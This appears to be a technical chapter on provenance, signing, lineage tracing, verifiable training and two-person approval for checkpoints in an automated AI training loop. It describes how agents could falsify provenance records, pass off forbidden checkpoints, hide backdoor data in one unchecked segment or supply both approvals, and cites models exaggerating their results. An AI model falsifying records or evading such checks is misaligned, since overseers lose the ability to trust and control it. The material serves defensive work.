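In 2025 Sigstore, an open-source project that provides signing certificates and a public log of signatures, released version 1.0 of its model-signing library. Sigstore developed the library with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The library calculates the digests, writes the manifest as an in-toto statement and signs it. It saves the signed statement in a separate file, along with what a recipient needs to check the signature, such as the signer's certificate.

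Red Hat demonstrates the library on a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family. Verification succeeds at first, but fails with a "signature mismatch" after Red Hat deletes one small configuration file, even though the weights are unchanged. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

The library covers integrity and the signer's identity. For candidate 137, it would fill in the digests and the last two rows of the table, but not the parent, code or datasets. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes trusted provenance as a future step, and CoSAI expects later releases to support it. A developer who wants a full provenance record today has to generate the missing entries with other tools.

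### SLSA's build levels

SLSA specifies how trustworthy a provenance record has to be. Version 1.2 defines four levels for builds, the processes that turn source code and other inputs into finished files. A training job fits this definition because it turns code, data and a parent checkpoint into a new checkpoint.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
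| Build L1 | A record exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Against mistakes |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Against tampering during the build |

Even at L3, a checkpoint's record can have gaps. SLSA requires the platform to list every parameter a job receives at the start, but only to make a best effort to list what the job fetches later. The record therefore includes a dataset named in the job's specification but may omit one that the script downloads halfway through. The developer can close this gap by blocking the job from fetching anything the specification doesn't list. The invented loop already does this for parent checkpoints and could extend the rule to datasets.

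SLSA also lets a job report the digests of its own output files. In an ordinary build, a false digest achieves little because the build script already controls what it produces. But an agent in a training loop could submit the digest of a forbidden checkpoint as the output of a harmless job, which would give that checkpoint a clean record. The platform should therefore calculate the digests itself.

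A file's SLSA level does not depend on the levels of its inputs. A candidate can reach L3 even if it descends from a downloaded model with no record, so the developer has to check each ancestor separately. SLSA's designers chose this rule because otherwise no project could reach a level before all its suppliers had.

SLSA stops tracing at source code that people wrote or reviewed. In an automated loop, agents write scripts that nobody may read, and a faulty or compromised model could have introduced an error into them. A record for such a script should name the agent and the checkpoint the agent was running on.

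### Why the training platform should hold the signing key

An agent that can write its own provenance record can falsify it, for example by leaving out a forbidden parent. The training platform should therefore write and sign the record, using information it collected itself. The scheduler has the job specification it started, and the storage service can list the files the job read. SLSA L3 requires the platform to keep the signing key in a secure system that the job's own code cannot reach.

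*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that similarly separates the agent from the record. The agent writes a lab notebook about its reasoning. The application separately logs each action, with SHA-256 digests of the files the agent read or wrote, and gives the agent no tool for writing to this log. Brueckner and colleagues wanted a record that could contradict exaggerated claims, which were the most common failure in their earlier tests of nine frontier models and appeared in 31.4% of assessments.

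The application labels each link between an action and a file as "observed" if it detected the agent using the file, "inferred" if several actions could explain a change, and "declared" if the agent only asserted the link. Declared links never get a better label. A checkpoint registry could use the same labels to separate what the platform measured from what an agent reported.

The design would need changes before it could protect a training cluster. The agent runs commands with the user's permissions, and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, so the agent could presumably edit it with an ordinary command. A cluster's records belong on a system that the agents' accounts cannot write to. The application also skips the digest for files above 512 MB and records only their size and time stamp. The invented loop's 20 GB shards are all the same size, so their sizes would not reveal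 a swap. Jobs on remote machines don't appear in the log.

The platform's administrators could also misuse a key. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) addresses this with confidential computing. In the prototype, built at Intel Labs, the training code runs in a protected area of the processor, and that area generates the signing key. When the job ends, a program signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the software the hardware measured at startup. An administrator can stop the job but should not be able to read the key or change the code unnoticed. The design assumes the hardware has no known flaws, and it does not cover physical attacks.

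Keeping the signing key safe does not help if an intruder changes what the platform builds. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders modified the build platform to add malicious code during each build. A training platform compromised this way would sign altered checkpoints with its genuine key.

### The log and stolen keys

After signing, the platform enters the record in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Instead of a simple chain like the access log's, logs of signatures usually use a Merkle tree. The log calculates a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and continues until one value is left:

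parent = H(left child, right child)

Changing any entry changes the value at the top. A proof that the log contains a given record consists of the neighboring digest at each step on the way up, about log₂ n digests for n entries. Candidate 137's record is number 16,737, so its proof needs at most 15 digests, or 480 bytes. As with the access log, the developer should regularly copy the top value to an outside system.

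The log is most useful when someone steals a signing key. Suppose an intruder copies the platform's key on the morning of day 100, and staff discover the theft on the morning of day 106. The intruder can sign false records dated day 50, and the signatures will be valid. Without independent evidence of when the platform signed each record, all 21,000 records are in doubt.

With a log, staff can trust the 19,800 records it contained before the theft. They reject any record dated before the theft that is missing from the log. They compare the 1,200 records from the six days after the theft with the scheduler's job history, and the platform signs the genuine ones again with a new key. If nobody knows when the theft happened, staff have to go back to the last day they are sure the key was safe.

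Replacing the key regularly also limits the damage. If the platform changes its key every 30 days, it signs 6,000 records with each key. The developer destroys the old private key, which creates signatures, but keeps the public key because nobody could verify the old records without it.

Sigstore replaces the signing key far more often. A training job proves its identity, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. An intruder who steals the key can therefore use it only for minutes. The log records the certificate and the signature. People can still verify the signature years later, because the log shows that the job signed the model while the certificate was valid.

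The intruder may instead impersonate a job and request new certificates. Sigstore relies on the log to expose this. In the invented loop, a program could check every log entry against the jobs the scheduler started and raise an alarm when an entry has no match.

Sigstore's public log suits published models better than secret ones. If the invented developer used it, competitors could count its 200 new entries a day and might learn which team signed them. SLSA suggests time-stamping services when a public log is unsuitable. The developer could run a private log and have an outside service time-stamp only the log's root hash.

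### The lineage graph

Each provenance record lists the inputs of one job. Together, the records form a graph with an arrow from each input to each output made from it. Spoczynski and colleagues also store a digest of each input's record in the output's record. If someone later alters an input's record, it no longer matches the digest stored in the records of the outputs made from it.

Many checkpoints have more than one parent, and some inherit no weights from a parent. CoSAI asks for a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes, distills or quantizes a model. The records accompanying these signatures need different details for each operation to make the lineage graph complete.

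| Kind of model | What its record should include |
|---|---|
| Merged checkpoint | The digest of every parent and its share in the average |
| Distilled model | The digest of the model it imitated and of the dataset of answers |
| Adapter | The digest of the base model it belongs to |
| Quantized variant | The digest of the original and the version of the conversion program |

A server may combine an adapter with its base model only in memory, so it has to log which pair it loaded. When a developer distills another company's model and can only send it queries, the developer has no digest of that model, so the record can give only a version name and a date. The other company could change the model without changing that name.

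The following invented example contains several of these cases.

| Item | Inputs in its record |
|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | Base model, dataset A |
| Candidate 2 | Base model, dataset B |
| Candidate 3 | Average of candidates 1 and 2 |
| Candidate 4 | Adapter for candidate 1, trained on dataset C |
| Dataset D | Answers written by candidate 3 |
| Candidate 5 | Base model, dataset D |
| Candidate 6 | 4-bit version of candidate 5 |

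Suppose the developer learns that someone poisoned dataset B and wants to find everything that descends from it. A program starts with a set S that contains only dataset B and repeatedly applies the rule

S ← S ∪ {every item with at least one input in S}

until S stops growing. It adds candidate 2, then candidate 3, then dataset D, then candidate 5 and finally candidate 6. Candidates 1 and 4 stay outside the set. A registry that tracked only weights would have found candidates 2 and 3 but missed 5 and 6, because candidate 5 started from the clean base model and met the poison only through another model's answers.

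The developer can use the same graph to find checkpoints trained on a compromised model's outputs. If candidate 3 is compromised, the program looks for datasets that candidate 3 wrote, graded or filtered. It finds dataset D and follows the arrows from there to candidates 5 and 6. Finding checkpoints that contain candidate 3's own weights would require a separate search. The developer will usually run both searches but should keep the results apart, because a model that contains another model's weights may behave differently from one that only learned from the other model's outputs.

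A checkpoint in the search results was exposed to the problem but may not have been affected by it. A small share of poisoned examples may have no effect, and averaging can weaken a hidden behavior. Staff can use the results to decide which checkpoints to isolate and test first.

Missing records can make the search overlook a checkpoint. If each of the 22 ancestors of Athanor's final checkpoint independently had a 1% chance of lacking a record, the chance of at least one gap would be

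1 − 0.99²² ≈ 20%

During an investigation, the developer should therefore treat a checkpoint with incomplete ancestry as possibly affected.

### A working registry: SLAI T-Rex

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research institute, built a registry while adapting DeepSeek-V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to planning and optimization problems. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes five stages that the registry links:

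1. further pretraining on texts about the subject
2. fine-tuning on worked examples
3. conversion of the weights to the Hugging Face format
4. deployment on a server
5. evaluation

When a stage finishes, its program writes a manifest with the actual file paths, important settings and links to earlier stages. One copy stays next to the output and another goes to a central registry, so someone who receives only the weights folder can look up where the weights came from. The registry identifies a model by its manifest rather than by the server's name or address, because staff can put new weights behind an old address.

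The institute needed these links to support its own results. On one test, a smaller model scored 48.73% after fine-tuning alone and 59.39% when fine-tuned from a checkpoint with the additional pretraining. This comparison means little unless the team can show which checkpoint fine-tuning started from.

Each link has a confidence level:

| Level | Basis for the link |
|---|---|
| Exact manifest | The later stage read the manifest of the earlier one |
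| Path match | The path from which one job loaded matches the path where another job saved |
| Inferred from log | Reserved for future use |
| Missing | Too little information to establish a link |

The registry links the two training stages only by matching paths. If someone overwrites the first checkpoint, the path still matches and the registry shows the wrong parent. Digests would reveal the change, but the registry's description mentions neither digests nor signatures. The design helps honest staff trace their experiments, which is roughly what SLSA expects at L1, but it would not stop an insider or agent from editing a manifest.

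The registry also allows incomplete records. Staff can add old experiments later from saved configuration files. An evaluation still runs without a deployment manifest, but its scores are then not automatically linked to specific weights. This made the registry easier to introduce without disrupting existing work. In an unattended loop, the developer could instead require the manifest, since a program can supply it every time.

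### What the records cost

The best available measurements come from Atlas, whose prototype Spoczynski and colleagues tested on two fine-tuning tasks, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results, using base models of about 2 billion parameters. Training overhead stayed below 8%, and most of it came from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and give no absolute times.

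The percentages may not apply to the invented loop, whose model is about 50 times as large as those 2-billion-parameter models. Verification would take about 50 times as long on the same equipment. Caching works when parts of a model stay the same, but full training usually changes every shard. The loop could still reuse results for datasets, code and parent checkpoints that many jobs share.

Red Hat, Sigstore and CoSAI do not give signing times for large models, so these figures are rough estimates. Creating the signature takes a fraction of a second because it covers only the manifest. Calculating the digests takes most of the time. If one processor core handles 1 GB per second, the weights of one candidate take 200 seconds, or 20 seconds with one core for each shard. A day's 200 candidates need about 11 core-hours, which is very little for a cluster that trains models of this size.

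The full training state takes up 1.4 TB, or 70 files of 20 GB, and a single core would need more than 23 minutes to hash it. If a job saved its state every half hour and waited for the digests, training would take 78% longer. With 70 cores working in parallel, the delay would be 20 seconds per save, or about 1%. CoSAI recommends separate digests for each file of a large model, and for parts of files when the model is extremely large. With separate digests, a server that only runs the model can check the ten weight files and ignore the other 60.

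The platform can avoid most of the waiting by calculating the digests while the data is in memory on its way to storage. This is also safer, because if the platform calculated them after saving, an intruder could change a shard first and get a valid signature for the altered file. If a job crashes during a save, the platform should not sign anything. No other job should load an unsigned checkpoint, because it is either incomplete or suspicious.

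Converting a checkpoint to another format, or dividing it into larger shards, changes every digest even if the weights stay the same. Each conversion therefore needs its own record linking the old root digest to the new one. Without it, the converted checkpoint appears not to derive from any earlier model.

The records are small enough for the developer to keep long after it has deleted the checkpoints. At 10 KB per record, the invented loop would produce 2 MB of records a day, or 730 MB a year.

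Large models train on many machines at once, and each machine usually saves its own part of the checkpoint, called a shard. It is fastest for each machine to calculate its shard's digest and send it to the platform for signing. But a compromised machine could then submit the digest of an altered shard, and the platform would sign it. Spoczynski and colleagues leave coordinating several protected machines to future work. Until someone solves that problem, the platform can recalculate a random sample of digests from the stored files. This catches careless errors but not a machine that altered its weights before saving them.

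## Checking that a provenance record is true

Suppose an intruder controls the platform that trains the day's 137th candidate in the invented loop. The intruder adds 200 poisoned examples to the training data, and the platform signs a record that omits them. The signature is valid and the digests match the checkpoint, but the record is false. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that signed records only shift trust from the checkpoint to whoever signs for it.

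Software developers can check a provenance record with reproducible builds. An independent party compiles the same source code in the same environment and should get the same file, bit for bit. A different digest reveals tampering, and if the build log goes missing, repeating the build recreates it. This usually doesn't work for training, because two runs of the same procedure tend to end in different weights even without tampering, so a different digest doesn't prove that anyone altered the checkpoint. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a lost training record can't be recreated either, because a second run would produce a different checkpoint. A developer therefore has to save evidence during training so that the record can be checked later.

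### Why two honest runs differ

The rounding that can make a replayed answer differ from the original also makes training runs differ, because the rounded result depends on the order of additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware.

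*OPEN-1B*, by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026), lists several such sources of difference. Gensyn trained a language model that anyone can check step by step.

| Source of difference | What happens | Gensyn's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of additions | Each type of chip adds in its own order | One fixed order on all hardware |
| Multiplying and adding | Some programs round once, others twice | Always round twice |
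| Numbers very close to zero | Some chips keep them, others treat them as zero | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| Random numbers | The same seed gives different sequences on different chips | Calculate each number from the seed and its position |
| Order of the data | It changes with the number of GPUs | Fix the order before dividing the data among GPUs |

Rounding differences start in the last digits, but they can grow because each training step builds on the rounded results of the one before. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way produce meaningfully different models.

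Software settings do not always make runs repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes repeated runs of a finished model on Nvidia's GH200 hardware that matched exactly at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode, which is meant to make results repeatable, did not fix this. The cause was one attention routine in an Nvidia library, and switching it off made every position match without slowing the model down. Changing the GPU type can also change the results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that three Nvidia GPU types calculated different values even with a method designed to reduce such differences. The paper's replacement method gave identical results on all three, but only for the linear layers, which multiply inputs by tables of weights.

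### What exact repetition costs

Developers can make training repeat exactly if they accept slower runs. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. With one common attention program, deterministic training can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%, although the paper's scheduling method makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times as fast. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that fixing the order of additions in matrix multiplication reduces its speed by about 20%. It also reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic from end to end.

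Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model learns from answers it writes during training, so one different token can change everything that follows. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how deterministic text generation at first reduced throughput by about 61.5% and later by about 34%, after which developers extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order of additions the same regardless of how many GPUs share the model, so that the generating and training programs calculate identical probabilities.

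These results weaken the claim that training is inherently impossible to reproduce, but most cover repeated runs on the same kind of machine. An outside auditor with different hardware needs training to be reproducible across hardware types, the stricter property Gensyn aimed for, which takes far more computation.

Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. In a speed test on the same number of GPUs, ordinary PyTorch processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as Gensyn's system. Gensyn also calculated a digest of the training state at every step, which widens the gap to 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this added delay by calculating the digests on the GPUs.

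To check one step, an auditor's machine repeats the work of all 48 GPUs in sequence. It adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster, updates the weights and compares the result with the published digest. At the speed Gensyn measured, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. The company therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. The math library that makes the results identical is proprietary, which limits how closely outsiders can examine it.

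A developer checking its own loop can use the same type of GPU and the same container image for both runs, so it needs only the less demanding kind of repetition. Data preparation, format conversion and quantization are easy to repeat anyway, and Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking them by digest and using other methods for the training itself. In the invented loop, merged checkpoints can also be checked by digest if the software adds the weights in a fixed order.

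### Three earlier methods

Before deterministic training became practical, researchers looked for checks that could tolerate small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a model's owner to be able to prove that they, and not a thief, had trained it. Their method has four steps:

1. During training, the owner regularly saves a checkpoint and records which examples the model used in between.
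2. A verifier selects some of the segments between neighboring checkpoints.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training with the recorded examples.
4. The verifier accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint.

The verifier can save computing power by checking fewer segments. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports that, in a related system, checking 50 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) took 6.1% of the training time.

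Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. Later papers showed that attackers could forge acceptable logs with less computation, in part by exploiting the tolerance for rounding errors. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without understanding the mathematics of training better. Making forgery take as much computation as training is also a poor goal for an automated training loop, because an intruder who hides poisoned data in a developer's cluster may have plenty of computing power and no reason to save any.

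Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for traces of the data in the weights. A model usually predicts an example better just after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

where the loss is the size of the prediction error. To take invented numbers, suppose the average loss on unseen examples is 2.0, and the loss on d falls from 1.98 to 1.80 between two checkpoints. M then rises from 0.02 to 0.20, which suggests that the model trained on d during that segment. If M does not rise for many examples that the record assigns to a segment, the model probably never trained on them. The effect appeared in several small language models and was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

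The trainer must also commit to the random seed and the data order in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could search for a seed or order that makes a false dataset appear to produce the finished weights. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, although suspicious segments still need a re-run. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the method is provably secure, and they expect it to miss datasets that differ from the claimed one by only a few examples. That gap is serious because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

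In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed optimistic verifiable training, in which users accept a model unless an auditor finds a discrepancy. The trainer records how certain values were rounded, and the auditor rounds them the same way to reach the same weights on different hardware. This can expose a single altered step, but the auditor must repeat the training, which roughly doubles the computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues add that such audits either reveal private weights and data or need as much computing power as the original run.

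### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines re-runs with a statistical test and is designed for scientists who check one another's experiments. The trainer first publishes a blueprint with the dataset, model design, settings and procedure of one planned run. The trainer and the verifier then each train a model from this blueprint.

The trainer divides each epoch into segments of 50 steps and saves each segment's starting state, list of examples and final weights. At the end of the epoch, the trainer combines the digests of these files into a Merkle tree and publishes its root, which commits the trainer to the files without revealing them. A random draw after publication selects the segments the verifier will check. The trainer keeps the files for those segments and deletes the rest. In the tests, this cut peak storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what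 keeping every checkpoint would need.

The verifier repeats each selected segment and calculates

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w denotes the starting weights, w′ the final weights the trainer committed to, and ŵ the weights from the re-run. The bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. If e is close to 0, the re-run closely matches the committed weights. If the trainer skipped the segment and submitted the starting weights as the final ones, e is 1. The verifier sets the tolerance by re-running segments of their own honest run and multiplying the largest error by ten.

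The statistical test needs no checkpoints. At every step, the trainer reports 15 or 16 figures, such as the size of the gradient. A judge model trained on the verifier's own run checks these figures for unusual patterns. A simpler check measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. If a saboteur flips the sign of a share s of the gradient's entries, this measure falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, which is 64% when 10% of the entries are flipped and 16% when 30% are.

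Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 models with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters to classify physics data, tell cats from dogs or reconstruct handwritten digits. The trainer was honest in some runs, and in others flipped gradient signs, corrupted training examples, or skipped part of the training and made up the missing figures. The table covers the 1,620 runs of the main experiment.

| Outcome | Physics data | Cats and dogs | Digits |
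|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Runs with flipped signs accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with corrupted examples accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with 10% skipped accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Runs with 30% skipped accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Runs with 50% skipped accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F1 score | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |

The F1 score is 1 if the verifier rejects every dishonest run and no honest one. Rejecting everything would score 0.40.

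The re-runs alone matched the full system on two tasks and scored slightly better on the third. The judge model rejected almost no runs at its standard setting. None of the statistical detectors could distinguish runs with made-up figures from genuine runs, because the forger had copied real figures and added a little noise.

The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once, mostly because the verifier trains a model too. Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A developer with many similar jobs could keep the re-runs, drop the judge model and reuse one set of honest runs to set the tolerance.

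The invented loop's model is 200,000 times as large as the largest model in the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the public ledger or test their protocol against forgers who design their logs to survive a re-run. The protocol also does not yet check that the segments join up and end at the submitted model, so a trainer could submit segments from one run and weights from another.

### How many segments to re-run

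If a trainer has falsified a fraction f of the segments and the verifier re-runs k random ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose an automated training loop runs 200 jobs a day, and each job takes 1,200 steps and saves its training state every 50 steps. The day's jobs then produce 4,800 segments between saved states. If an intruder falsified 240 of them (5%), re-running 45 segments chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of exposing the intruder and would take less than 1% of the day's training computation.

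The formula assumes that the trainer commits to every segment before learning which ones the verifier will check. If the verifier checks a fixed number of segments and the system reveals them gradually, a trainer who has seen the last one can falsify the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same small probability each time, so that the trainer cannot use earlier choices to predict later ones.

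The formula also assumes that a falsified segment always fails its re-run. One dishonest trainer in the SciCheck experiments escaped detection because the verifier drew the segment in which the real training had stopped. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, so e was 0.58, which was within the task's loose tolerance of 0.65.

The biggest problem is tampering confined to one segment. If a verifier re-runs k of the N segments, chosen at random, the chance of including the altered one is k/N. That chance was between 1.5% and 12% in the SciCheck experiments and would be 0.9% in the invented loop. An intruder who needs only a few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor can put them all in one segment. To have a 90% chance of catching this, the verifier would have to re-run 90% of the segments.

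The developer in this example can do better than a random sample by re-running every segment of the two promoted candidates. This takes 48 segments, about as many as the random sample, and leaves none of the candidates' training unchecked. If training is deterministic, the developer can repeat each of these jobs from its parent checkpoint and compare only the final digests. Deterministic mode has to be on for all 200 jobs, because nobody knows in advance which two will be promoted. The re-runs must also take place on a separate system, or an intruder who altered the original run could alter the re-run in the same way.

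### Training on hardware that signs its own record

Re-runs are unnecessary if the hardware can show which program it ran. Intel's prototype of this, Atlas, handled models of about 2 billion parameters. The Atlas paper also cites a system for fine-tuning language models in protected processors, with a reported overhead of less than 10% for models such as Llama 2, the smallest of which has 7 billion parameters.

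These systems mainly protect the CPU, but GPUs do most of the calculation in large training runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore divides the work between the two. The protected CPU keeps the model and the random numbers and updates the weights, while an ordinary GPU calculates the gradients. The CPU then recalculates a random sample of the GPU's results to check them. This requires less CPU work than training entirely on the CPU, but as with other sampling methods, a single false result may go undetected.

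Newer GPUs can join the protected area. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its memory or the direct links between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, was designed to encrypt both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on Blackwell systems, a verifier receives one signed statement about the CPU-side software and another about the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both statements pass verification.

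It is unclear how much confidential computing would slow large training runs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured throughput losses of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model, but it tested only inference, on a single GPU. Cesarano and Monperrus write that hardware-based attestation does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

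The signed statement covers the software the machine loaded at startup. It is still correct if the approved program then reads a poisoned dataset, so the program has to calculate the digest of every file it reads and include it in the record. The verifier must also trust the chip's manufacturer, because the statement's signature depends on the manufacturer's key.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove to a regulator that certain data produced a checkpoint, while keeping the data and the weights private. Unlike sampling, a proof of the full training run covers every step, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

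The obstacle is the time needed to create the proof. Among the earlier systems that Liang and colleagues compare, Kaizen handled the largest model, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and took 882 seconds to prove each training step. At that rate, proving a job of 1,200 steps would take more than 12 days. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one training step of the invented model would take about 100 days.

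Proofs of adapter training take less computation because the training changes far fewer weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the whole training step, from the model's predictions to the weight update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that creating a proof takes 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the adapter. One machine creating the proofs one after another would need almost two days for an epoch of 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter. The finished proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds.

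Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training steps by having the trainer prove a test result instead. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them, and then proves the model's loss on those texts. The team calculated from measurements of the individual operations that proving would take 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Committing to the weights adds roughly two minutes per billion parameters, but is done only once per checkpoint.

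This kind of proof could support the scores in a checkpoint's record. It can't show whether the parent, code and data in the same record are correct, because any training process that produced those weights would give the same result.

### Harmful models with accurate records

These methods all test whether training followed the record, but not whether the plan was good. Nguyen and colleagues state that their system checks a run against its blueprint but does not check how the scientist arrived at that blueprint. In an automated loop, an agent may have chosen the data because it raised a flawed test score, and an accurate re-run would produce the same flawed model.

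A provenance record can be accurate even when the training data is faulty. In one real case, a faulty dataset taught one of Anthropic's models to misbehave. The code ran as written and nobody had swapped the data, so an accurate record could have listed every input. A deterministic re-run would have reproduced the same model, including the unwanted behavior.

An accurate record is still useful once somebody notices a problem. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that an audit of Gensyn's model lets people know exactly which data to search for biases, though it doesn't remove them. In a loop, someone still has to look at the data and the model's behavior before a candidate gains users or influences the next round of training.

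## Two-person approval for promotion

People can study only a few of the loop's candidate checkpoints each day, so the developer has to decide which promotions need human approval. Software can handle the early stages, but two people should approve a checkpoint before it gains users or influence over later versions.

### Five stages

The table shows one way to divide a checkpoint's career in the invented loop.

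| Stage | Who or what uses the checkpoint | Who approves the move |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The evaluator and the experiment that produced it | Nobody, since every saved checkpoint starts here |
| Evaluated | The same experiment, which may start new runs from it | Software, once the signed test results arrive |
| Internal use | Employees, as an assistant or a coding agent | Two people |
| Trainer or judge | Jobs in which it writes or grades training data, or scores other candidates | Two people, after stricter tests |
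| Release | Customers and outside partners | Two people, after the company's release review |

A checkpoint also influences the next round of training when a run starts from it. If people had to approve every such start, they would be involved in nearly every iteration of the loop. Within one experiment, the developer can let software choose the starting checkpoint, because each descendant inherits its parent's label and has to pass its own tests. Two people should approve the checkpoint before other experiments build on it, just as they would approve a trainer.

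Promoting a checkpoint to trainer or judge is easy to overlook because it brings no new users. Staff can switch off a faulty internal assistant, but switching off a faulty trainer or judge doesn't repair the models it has already affected. Candidate 137, for example, learned from an earlier candidate's math solutions and may have picked up its faults. A faulty judge can give high scores to candidates that share its fault, and the loop then builds on them. If staff take a week to notice, the judge will have scored 1,400 candidates and influenced 14 promotions.

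Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that when flaws from automated research reach a trained model, they may go undetected, and fixing them is costly because the developer has to retrain the model. They add that rules tied to public release don't address this risk, since developers use their newest models internally first. They cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research.

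The boundary between internal use and training is unclear. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and some of that code may train the next model. The developer could base the distinction on write access, so that a model that can change training code, training data or the evaluator needs the same approval as a trainer.

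### The gate, step by step

Suppose agent 3 nominates candidate 137 as a judge of other candidates' math solutions. A program that the loop's agents cannot change first makes four checks:

1. It recalculates the root digest from the stored files and compares it with the signed provenance record.
2. It follows the lineage back through every ancestor, and stops if one lacks a record or is under investigation.
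3. It confirms that the evaluator's signed results refer to the same root digest.
4. It confirms that the results include every test required of a judge.

The third check prevents anyone from promoting the wrong file on the basis of another file's good score. A 4-bit version of the judge, which staff might run to save memory, has a different digest and needs its own tests.

*RESEARCHLOOP* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a comparable gate for research papers written with AI help. Agents can submit evidence for a claim, but only the gate can admit the claim to the paper, using a fixed list of required files. Xia and Wang keep the list and the record of claims outside the agent, because an agent that managed its own checklist could rewrite it or lose it at the end of a session. Like the software half of the promotion gate, their gate can confirm that the required evidence exists, but someone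 still has to judge whether the evidence is good.

If candidate 137 passes all four checks, the program draws two people at random from a pool of qualified approvers, excluding researcher 18, whom agent 3 was working for. The program also has to identify people rather than accounts, for example by their hardware keys, so that an agent with two accounts can't supply both approvals.

The approvers can't compare two models by reading 100 billion weights in each, so they need a readable summary of what changed. It could show the datasets and settings that differ from those of the current judge, the test results for both models, and any test that candidate 137 failed. It should also include the number of candidates the loop tried, because the best of 200 noisy scores probably overstates how good that candidate is.

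Each approver then signs a statement that contains the root digest, the new role, the reason and an expiry date. The key service releases candidate 137's decryption key to judging jobs only while the service holds two valid approvals. If anyone changes the file, its digest no longer matches the signed one and the approvals are void. When the approvals expire, for example after 14 days, the checkpoint loses the role unless two people renew it.

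### Where the rule comes from

Control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires two people to approve certain actions and leaves each organization to decide which ones. NIST presents this dual authorization as a protection against insiders. It suggests rotating the duty so that two people have less opportunity to collude, and it advises caution where public safety or the environment may require an immediate response.

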